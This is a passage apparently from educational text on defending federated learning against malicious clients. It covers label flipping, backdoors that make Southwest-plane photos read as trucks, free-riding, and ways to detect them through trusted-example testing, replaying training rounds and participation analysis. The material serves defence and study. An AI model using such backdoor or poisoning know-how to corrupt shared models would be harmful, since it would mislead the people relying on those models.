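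| Entries without any pattern | Faulty memory or a numerical error | Random noise | Repeating the same training on the same device and on another |
| Almost no change | Data the model already fits, or a program that crashed | Free-riding | Training logs; the model's loss on the client's data |
| Large changes for one class | Many examples of that class | Label flipping or a backdoor | Trusted examples of that class; inspection of the client's labels |

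Testing the model's behaviour can provide some of this evidence. The server can add a suspect update to the shared model and compare the two models on examples with trusted labels. In the Southwest case, a few photographs of Southwest planes would be enough. The attacker's update should make the model more likely to call them trucks, while an honest client's should make it more likely to call them planes. The server could use unusual changes in the last-layer weights for "truck" and "plane" to choose which photographs to test.

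A positive result of this kind is much more informative than a negative one. If the model fails on a particular kind of input only after a client's update, the server has found real harm, whereas finding no failure may only mean that the server hasn't tried the trigger.

The server can also ask a client to repeat a round from the same starting model, with the same data order and random numbers. An honest client should be able to reproduce its update almost exactly, while a client that made up its update and didn't save it could not. A client that trained on poisoned data would also pass, so the data must be inspected too. Inspecting data is feasible for hospitals under contract but hardly for millions of phones.

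Under secure aggregation, the server can test only the combined model. If it knows who took part in each round, it can check whether a backdoor grows stronger mainly when a certain client participates. This takes many rounds, and several clients may fit the pattern equally well.

Even proof that a client's data contains triggers or false labels does not show that the client intended an attack. Someone else may have planted the examples in a public dataset, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, or a software error may have shifted every label by one row. The server's operator can justify excluding a harmful update without knowing the cause, but accusing the client of an attack requires evidence about people, such as records of who changed the data or training program and what they knew at the time.
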